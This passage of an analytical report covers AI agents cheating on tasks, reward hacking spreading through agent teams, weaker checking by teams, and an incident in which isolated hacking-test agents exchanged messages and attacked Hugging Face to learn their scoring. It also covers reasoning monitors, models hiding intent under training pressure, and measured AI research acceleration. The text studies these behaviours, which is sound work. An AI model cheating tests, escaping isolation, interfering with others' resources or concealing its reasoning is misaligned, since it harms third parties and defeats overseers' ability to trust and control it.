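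The AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the company repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

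OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. If a company gave each model 10,000 equally tempting tasks a day, it could expect about 80 cases of cheating from Astra and 6,280 from Flash.

All these models learned from large amounts of human writing, so training on human text alone does not ensure honest work. Cheating rates vary widely even within one company, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Differences in post-training most likely explain the variation, although the models also differ in age and ability. Researchers cannot tell from these rates why a model behaved well. A model that is honest on office tasks may also show less restraint elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model with the lowest cheating rate, attempted attacks in almost a third of AISI's scenarios.

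### Whether further training wears the character away

These results fit two different views of the human template. On the optimistic view, human text gives a model a character that influences what it does, and developers need to get better at choosing that character. On the pessimistic view, the character is superficial, and reinforcement learning gradually replaces it with whatever earns the most reward.

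Some invented numbers show how the pessimistic view could come true. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of programming tasks. Cheating always passes the tests, whereas honest work passes half the time. If each round of training multiplies the odds of cheating by the ratio of the two success rates, the odds double every round. After seven rounds the model cheats on about 56% of tasks, and after ten on about 91%. But if the developer catches three-quarters of the cheating and counts it as failure, cheating succeeds half as often as honest work, and its odds halve every round.

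A decent starting character could therefore survive a lot of reinforcement learning if developers catch most of the cheating. Cheating will probably get harder to catch as tasks get longer and fewer people can check the work.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons for optimism. The first is that adapting a character the model can already imitate is an easy way to satisfy post-training, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. The second is their impression, which they have not measured, that the persona theory did not become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. They accept that much more post-training could create goals that don't belong to any character, since reinforcement learning has produced superhuman chess programs without any human examples.

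A comment on the forum version of *The persona selection model* raises a middle possibility from the AI 2027 scenario, in which heavy reinforcement learning distorts the existing character without replacing it. The replays fit this fairly well. Mythos 5 could still recognise harm when asked, but when it had a task to finish, its reasoning tended to favour whatever let it continue.

The insecure-code experiments favour the optimistic view. Changing what the training implied about the character was enough to prevent the wider damage, which is hard to explain if the character is only superficial. But a short period of extra training is a much milder test than the long reinforcement learning companies use on their strongest models, so the result may not hold for those models.

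Whether AI trained on human text acquires human motives affects which safeguards will work. If misconduct comes from familiar faults such as ambition or resentment, researchers can look inside a model for the patterns that represent those faults in human text. If training creates a drive unlike anything in that text, those searches could miss it, and adding better role models to the training data might improve only the model's conversation.

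None of these experiments gave a model a realistic chance to take control of the world, the situation in which Carlsmith thinks strange motives would be most dangerous. They also don't show how an upload would respond to the same pressure. She would start with motives of her own instead of learning to imitate someone else's, but selecting altered copies by their test scores, as in Shulman's scenario, could gradually remove those motives too.

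## Experiments and incidents with many AI agents working side by side

One argument for having many AI systems is that they might keep one another in check. To do that, an AI must notice when another misbehaves, then stop it, or at least not copy it. Researchers can now test this on groups of AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks with little human direction.

The result may depend on which models are in the group and whom they work for. Copies of one model probably share most of their faults, while models from rival developers may share fewer. Agents can also work for owners with different goals, whichever model they run on. A multipolar world would mix all of these. For example, a bank might run a thousand copies of one company's model, and they would deal every day with another company's model working for the bank's customers. Most experiments so far have used copies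 of a single model.

### How cheating spreads through a group

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, with the design and predictions of each experiment recorded in advance. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and was forbidden to cheat on the tests. One test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and gave the wrong answer needed to pass it. Working alone, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time.

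Vaid then put copies of Luna in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of their earlier submissions. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A third of the agents had cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated.

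A single accepted cheat had a large effect on three OpenAI models:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 44% cheated | 9% | 17% |
| **One** | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| **Three** | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained a cheat that had been accepted. This kind of contagion is therefore not inevitable.

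Another copy of Luna reviewed the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a working method. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but other agents can still see the method.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the cheat was labelled as accepted. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled cheats, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two.

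Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds where the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The cheating did not always last. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so restarting agents may limit the spread. These results all come from programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted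 the first cheat in most of the experiments.

A simulated mathematics conference at Google DeepMind went wrong in a similar way. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) recounts how one of 100 agents found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing. Some agents adopted the trick and others reported it, including one that wrote a technical report proposing a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the discovery, before any human had read the complaints. Vaid notes that the agents who objected had no tools to stop the cheating.

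### Why a team may check less than one agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of AI agents is as careful as one agent working alone. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 to meet the safety target. That would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

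A single Claude agent usually made safer choices than a team of one manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model. The gap was largest for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested. The share of cases its teams caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share it caught as a single agent. For the two least capable models, the gap was about 5 points or less. But on a second task, building a news recommender that limited misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Neither a model's ability nor its behaviour when working alone reliably predicted how a team of its copies would behave.

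Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. For example, an AI programmer assigned to read patient files may notice that the finished program sends sick people home, but treat this as a colleague's problem, although it would have fixed the fault if working alone. In the transcripts, teams were less likely to test the whole program, discover harm and try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours shrank the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. This is good evidence for the explanation, but it is only a correlation, and the same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the recommender task.

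Neither a group chat nor peer review among the agents reliably helped, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one programmer with authority to change anyone's code. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

A company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, but rival companies and states have no common manager who could appoint one for all of them. They would have to agree on an inspector and let it overrule them, giving up some of the independence that makes a balance of power attractive.

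### Agents that serve different owners

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents with different owners and no common goal. It used 77 scenarios and reported results for five models, one at a time. In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared one overnight computing budget that was too small to run every job. The table gives the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible result.

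| Model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could talk | Separate agents that could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 32% | 12% | 2% |

As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

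In other scenarios, the agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. Separate agents met the request about half as often as a single agent did. In more than half of the runs with Claude teams, an agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support.

Common rules fixed many of these failures. When agents in a simulated clinic were told to book urgent patients for the same day and to act on information from other callers, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that a single agent had achieved. For group bookings, Paliskara and colleagues added a software check that made an agent read its messages before it paid. When they reran cases that Opus 5 teams had failed, 73% succeeded with the check and 46% without it. This is encouraging for a multipolar world, because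 rivals are more likely to agree on rules than to accept a single boss.

These comparisons also favour the single agent because it was trying to serve everyone. The main argument for dividing power is that it protects people if the agent in charge has bad aims. A fairer test would give some of the single agents a hidden goal, then compare the damage they do with the damage one such agent could do in a divided team.

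### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models' hacking skills by starting tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

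Many of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They divided the work, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Shulman expected copies of one uploaded mind to cooperate and sacrifice themselves in this way. These agents were not uploads, and they also got in one another's way, but their behaviour makes his expectation more plausible.

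More than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board as the attack gathered pace quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Most of the agents OpenAI started never used the board, and those that did were often already looking for ways to cheat, so the figure does not apply to all of them. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on AI to read the enormous records, and expect some errors remain.

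According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents read the board and refused to take part, one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, and a few acted to stop a transfer of private data. But the refusals did not end the attack, and peers could also overcome an agent's doubts. One agent paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO".

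*The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer site with no named author, reports that three agents considered warning humans. It adds that METR, a research group whose staff took part in the investigation, found no evidence that any agent tried to warn them.

### Whether a mix of models would do better

Nearly all the agents in the incident were copies of one model, so a mix of different models might have included more dissenters. The evidence on mixed groups is limited and conflicting.

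In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied groups of AI agents that wrote code, screened job applicants or reviewed scientific papers. The agents' opinions converged as they exchanged views. In the hiring task, one agent with biased instructions influenced the others, and the bias persisted after the researchers removed that agent. Mixing models from different developers did not solve the problem, because the models often missed the same things. The coding teams produced fewer security holes overall, but they became more prone to certain kinds that all their members overlooked.

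*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports similarly poor results for teams that mix small open models. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team was less accurate than a team using only the better model.

*The Interaction Tax* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Every team built from one model scored zero on at least one task, while a team of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini never did. The benefit came from the models' different strengths, and it disappeared within one round once they exchanged full solutions. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Keppo and colleagues, who found that larger numbers of agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion. That finding is directly relevant to Yudkowsky's fear that rival AIs would make deals at humanity's expense, although the agents were far weaker than the ones he has in mind.

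Copies of an agent can use shared resources better when their inputs differ. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to spread their requests between two services. They wasted less capacity when each received a different random number than when all nine received the same one.

How agents communicate may therefore matter as much as which models they run on. Suppose three inspectors each miss a dangerous fault 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. If the second and third read the first one's report and adopt its verdict, the group misses it 20% of the time. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) warns that such agents "look like several safeguards while acting as one". Collecting each inspector's verdict before showing it the others' verdicts is a sensible precaution.

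| Group | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies of one model with a common task or owner** | Vaid; Srinivasan and colleagues; most of the Hugging Face agents | Cheating spread, and teams often checked less |
| **Agents for different owners, one model at a time** | Paliskara and colleagues | Coordination suffered, but common rules often helped |
| **Different models on a common task** | Ganesh and colleagues; *The Cost of Consensus*; *The Interaction Tax* | Wider coverage in one study, shared failures in the others |
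| **Rival developers' models serving rival owners** | None of these studies | Unknown |

The last row is closest to the world that supporters of a balance among AIs describe. In that world, a company's agent might gain customers by exposing a rival's misconduct, whereas agents in these experiments had little to gain from reporting a cheat. Rivals might also profit from keeping quiet about each other's faults. Scale adds uncertainty too, since Vaid's largest networks had 256 agents, while OpenAI used 10,000 to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Noam Brown, who works on such systems at OpenAI, said that "we don't have very good science" on groups that large (Patel 2026, *Noam Brown*).

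### Monitoring from outside the group

Outside monitoring might have stopped the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. The company later ran the current version on the records and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate itself, after improving its monitoring with the incident in mind. An alert also has to reach someone who will act on it. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents leaving messages for one another in late May, but the people who led the security response in early July did not know how significant this was.

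Training a model against a monitor can also teach it to hide its intentions. Vaid describes an earlier experiment in which researchers penalised a model during training whenever a monitor found cheating in its reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. Developers therefore have a reason to keep some monitors out of training, though they then lose one way to correct what those monitors find.

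In a multipolar world, a developer could read its own agents' reasoning but would normally see only the actions of a rival's agents. Governments could require companies to let outside inspectors read records of the agents' reasoning and halt a run.

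## Measurements of acceleration inside AI companies

AI already does part of the research at the companies that build it. These companies can therefore check whether their models have started to improve faster, although nobody can observe *r*, the returns to research effort, under full automation. The most thorough check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, which tests AI models, access to data that outsiders do not normally see.

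### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

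The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic's models, main analysis** | 1.9 times |
| **95% confidence interval** | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
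| **Range across other ways of analysing the data** | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| **Models from all developers** | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in one year, whereas a pace of 1.1 times is hardly a change. METR judges overall that the pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It gives two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower than Anthropic's. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

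METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress rose from 10 points a year to 19, AI would account for about seven of the extra nine points. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

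Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Globaia's summary, METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

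There is some reason to trust that judgement. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also challenged the company over a later report. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

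### Why doubling progress takes far more than doubling labour

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why overall progress would speed up by much less than a factor of two if AI doubled every researcher's speed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence.

AI models improve through better software and more computing power for training. Suppose each contributes five points a year. If the contribution from computing power stays the same, software progress must triple, from 5 points to 15, to double the total from 10 to 20. If software contributes two-thirds of progress at the start, it has to speed up by a factor of 2.5 to double the total.

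Software progress depends on both researchers and computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so software progress is proportional to the square root of labour when the number of chips is fixed. Researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple software progress. The table follows this reasoning and assumes that software and training compute each contribute half of progress at the start.

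| How much faster researchers work | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| **2 times** | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| **4 times** | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| **9 times** | 3 times | 2 times |
| **12 times** | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Cotra estimates that researchers need to work four to nine times as fast to double progress at the start. The range is wide because the exact size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain. Keeping progress doubled requires a larger speedup, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, they may need to work about ten times as fast.

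A tenfold speed-up here means that every researcher can think, read, write and hold meetings ten times as fast. This is worth more than a tenfold increase in staff, because a larger staff wastes time coordinating and repeats each other's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold speed-up as one where the company would be equally happy to keep its AI assistance or to lose all of it and have technical staff who could do four hours' work in every hour. According to the post, it was very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even this level.

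Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to the estimate of ten. But METR's May review had found the company's staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because it was small and because earlier METR research had shown that people find such speed-ups hard to judge. Both numbers are rough, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Cotra's calculation assumes that computing power for experiments did not grow faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it probably did, because a company with faster researchers has a strong reason to buy them more chips. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since experiments and large training runs are separate uses of chips. Tadepalli uses a formula that gives labour slightly more weight than computing power (exponents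 of 0.55 and 0.45). With a fixed supply of chips, labour has to speed up about 7.4 times for software progress to triple. If computing power for experiments grows in step with labour, each only has to triple.

Tadepalli concludes that this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to below 50%. As a rough check, labour accounts for 55% of the gain in the formula when both grow together, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Separating AI's contribution from that of the extra chips matters for predicting what happens next, even if AI arguably deserves credit for chips the company bought only because AI made them useful. A software intelligence explosion has to keep going on roughly fixed hardware, and an acceleration that relied on a growing supply of chips is much weaker evidence that it could.

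### How much of the research AI does

By Anthropic's count, the share of its research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, researchers would finish their work only about 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would also have to save people most of their time on the other 74%.

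Measures of code give larger numbers. Tom's Hardware reports that AI writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its products and tools. Anthropic calculates in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. More code may just mean longer programs, or experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before.

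Tests with a fixed task avoid this problem. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

METR gave people a similar task in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that gives a model extra training. METR randomly assigned each of them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the newer model caused the difference, but the study covered only one task, which had an obvious measure of success.

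Choosing what to investigate is harder to automate than writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill in AI models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent always ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. The AI models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This matters for the models of self-improvement because an AI that gets more from each experiment is less limited by a shortage of chips.

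AI did badly on other tests of judgement. METR added some to its regular measurements in November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. When models designed new tests of AI ability, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results are compatible with *TasteVal*. An AI can be better than experts at finding an efficient way to reach a measurable result and still be poor at deciding which results are worth having. A company could hand much of its research to such an AI, but people would still have to set the goals.

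### Google DeepMind's different result

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

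In an interview that The News International covered on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both statements may be true. The situation could have changed between them, or AI may have helped keep the index rising steadily when progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas became harder to find. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, so the October report is better evidence about the pace.

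AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, yet progress seems to have doubled in speed at one company and stayed much the same at the other. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. Part of the difference may come from how the companies measure progress, since they use different indexes and nobody has published an outside assessment of Google DeepMind like METR's.

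### How sceptics read the same evidence

Experts disagreed about this kind of evidence before the recent measurements. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a workshop in July 2025. Some observers saw the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a "mundane extension of existing software tools".

One sceptical argument is that the acceleration came from a single large jump. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the company's old trend, or roughly five months of progress. Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about one point above it. If AI were speeding up all of Anthropic's research, one might expect Opus 4.7 to have benefited too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the jump, suggests that Mythos Preview may simply have been a larger model, in which case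 the faster pace could be temporary. It adds that Anthropic may tune its models to the benchmarks in its own index.

Before METR's report came out, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that no such explosion is imminent. He had earlier tried to convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public scale to see how large the jump really was.

Newer data have weakened the argument that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and was otherwise ordinary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit this pattern. But METR also had scores for newer, unreleased Anthropic models, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 times the old pace to 1.9. That increase is hard to explain if progress had returned to normal after Mythos.

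A better reason for caution is that progress has nearly doubled in speed before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. People had found a new method, and the pace then settled at a higher level. Anthropic's acceleration might be another one-time increase like this.

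A feedback loop would keep raising the pace, while a new method would raise it only once. One year of data can't distinguish the two. Even if the pace kept rising, that would not show how far it will rise, as Ord's counterexample to the smooth growth models illustrates. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but its view of them changed several times during the project, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

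Unlike many sceptics, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they doubt that this automation must end in superintelligence. They point to a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI affects the world.

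METR's tests of judgement fit this view, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the results were no surprise. The usual reply is that many tasks in AI research can be checked. A company can measure whether a new training method produces a better model, so AI research might accelerate long before AI becomes a good judge of philosophy. This reply is convincing for AI companies, but it does not answer the point about the wider world, where hospitals and courts cannot test a change overnight.

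*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of its effects. The measurements inside companies are fairly good evidence about direction, since AI is probably speeding up at least one leading company's research. They are much weaker evidence about speed, since even METR's main estimate is compatible with anything from a modest improvement to nearly three times the old pace.

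### How close the leading companies are

The case for a gradual takeoff with many systems assumes that no company gets far ahead. Epoch AI's public scores allow a direct test. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a difference in scores can be turned into months. This is how the main developers stood in mid-August 2026, by Epoch AI's figures:

| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind the leader |
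|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | |
| **OpenAI** | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | Less than 1 |
| **Moonshot** | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| **Google DeepMind** | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 |
| **Alibaba** | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| **xAI** | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5 |
| **DeepSeek** | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6 |
| **Meta** | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6 |

Eight developers in two countries were within about six months of one another. The margin of error on a score near the top is about three points, or nearly three months of progress, so the order of the first two developers is uncertain.

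The lead on the index also passed from one company to another five times between September 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI's models set ten of the 13 records in that period, Google DeepMind's set two and Anthropic's set one.

A larger gap opened briefly in November. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, against a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. That is a lead of about four months at the usual rate of improvement. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

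This is good evidence that AI can speed up research at a leading company without leaving its rivals behind, at least so far. OpenAI may be getting a similar boost from its own models, or ideas may be spreading as quickly as Hanson expects. But the gaps are large by the standard of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, in which a single winner is very likely if rivals lag by months while attacks and defences take days. A four-month lead would matter little between today's models, but it could be decisive once models can disable their rivals.

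The public scores also leave out the leading companies' most capable models, which they have not released. Anthropic's unreleased models raised METR's estimate of the company's pace. If one company releases each model as soon as it is ready and another keeps its models for internal research for six months, the two might tie on the public index although the second is half a year ahead. Companies can also run their own models with far more computing power than customers can afford, so the same model may be more useful inside the company than outside it.

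AI companies whose models score about the same on an index may still come to differ in resources. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If two companies started with equal revenue, and one grew 3.5-fold a year and the other tenfold, the faster-growing company would earn about eight times as much after two years and could buy far more chips. However, Anthropic started from a smaller base and may not be able to keep growing so fast.

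### The wider economy and the definitions of slow takeoff

None of this has yet transformed the economy. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. At 4.3% a year, output doubles in about 16 years, while doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year.

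Christiano's test has no result yet because world output has not doubled within either four years or one year. AI revenue gives an early hint, since annual tripling of AI output is roughly the line between slow and fast takeoff by this test. According to Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

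If AI output grew eightfold every year, the first one-year doubling of the economy would begin when AI output was a sixth of human output. World output would have risen by little more than a sixth before then, so the takeoff would count as fast. This projection may not hold, because revenue starts from a tiny share of the economy and growth this fast gets harder to sustain as the share rises. Revenue also excludes benefits that customers don't pay for.

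The calendar measure of takeoff starts when AI reaches about human level, so the measurements mostly cover the approach to takeoff. *TasteVal* and METR's tests of judgement suggest that AI has passed human experts in some parts of research but remains below them in others, so takeoff may have no single start date. If going from human level to far beyond it would have taken six years at the old pace, it would take three years at double the pace, which is still slow in the usual sense. If the pace kept doubling, it would take only months.

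Davidson's measure starts earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks across the economy. Anthropic's 26% comes from one company's research staff, who build the tools they use and can check much of their work automatically. That figure does not show that AI could do a quarter of the work of nurses, teachers or managers.

The evidence is clearest if a slow takeoff is defined as one with visible intermediate stages. Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new model set a record on Epoch AI's index every seven or eight weeks on average, and after the end of 2024 no record beat the previous one by more than about three months' worth of progress. The jump from 169 to 174 was larger. People outside the companies have so far had many intermediate systems to learn from, though they see them only when a company chooses to release them.

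Benchmark scores and lines of code provide little evidence about the pace of physical technology, which is Cotra's preferred measure. Evidence of faster progress would have to come from laboratories and factories. For example, batteries might begin to improve as much in one year as they used to in five.

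## Expert forecasts and deliberate slowdowns

After METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, several well-known forecasters moved their forecasts earlier. Some also want companies to slow down deliberately. If the new forecasts are right, a slow takeoff may require such a deliberate slowdown.

### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published new forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The main milestone is a *superhuman AI researcher*, reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors think this will probably happen in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody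 deliberately slows AI down by much.

They reached the first date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| **Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line** | July or September 2027 |
| **Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does** | Late 2027 |
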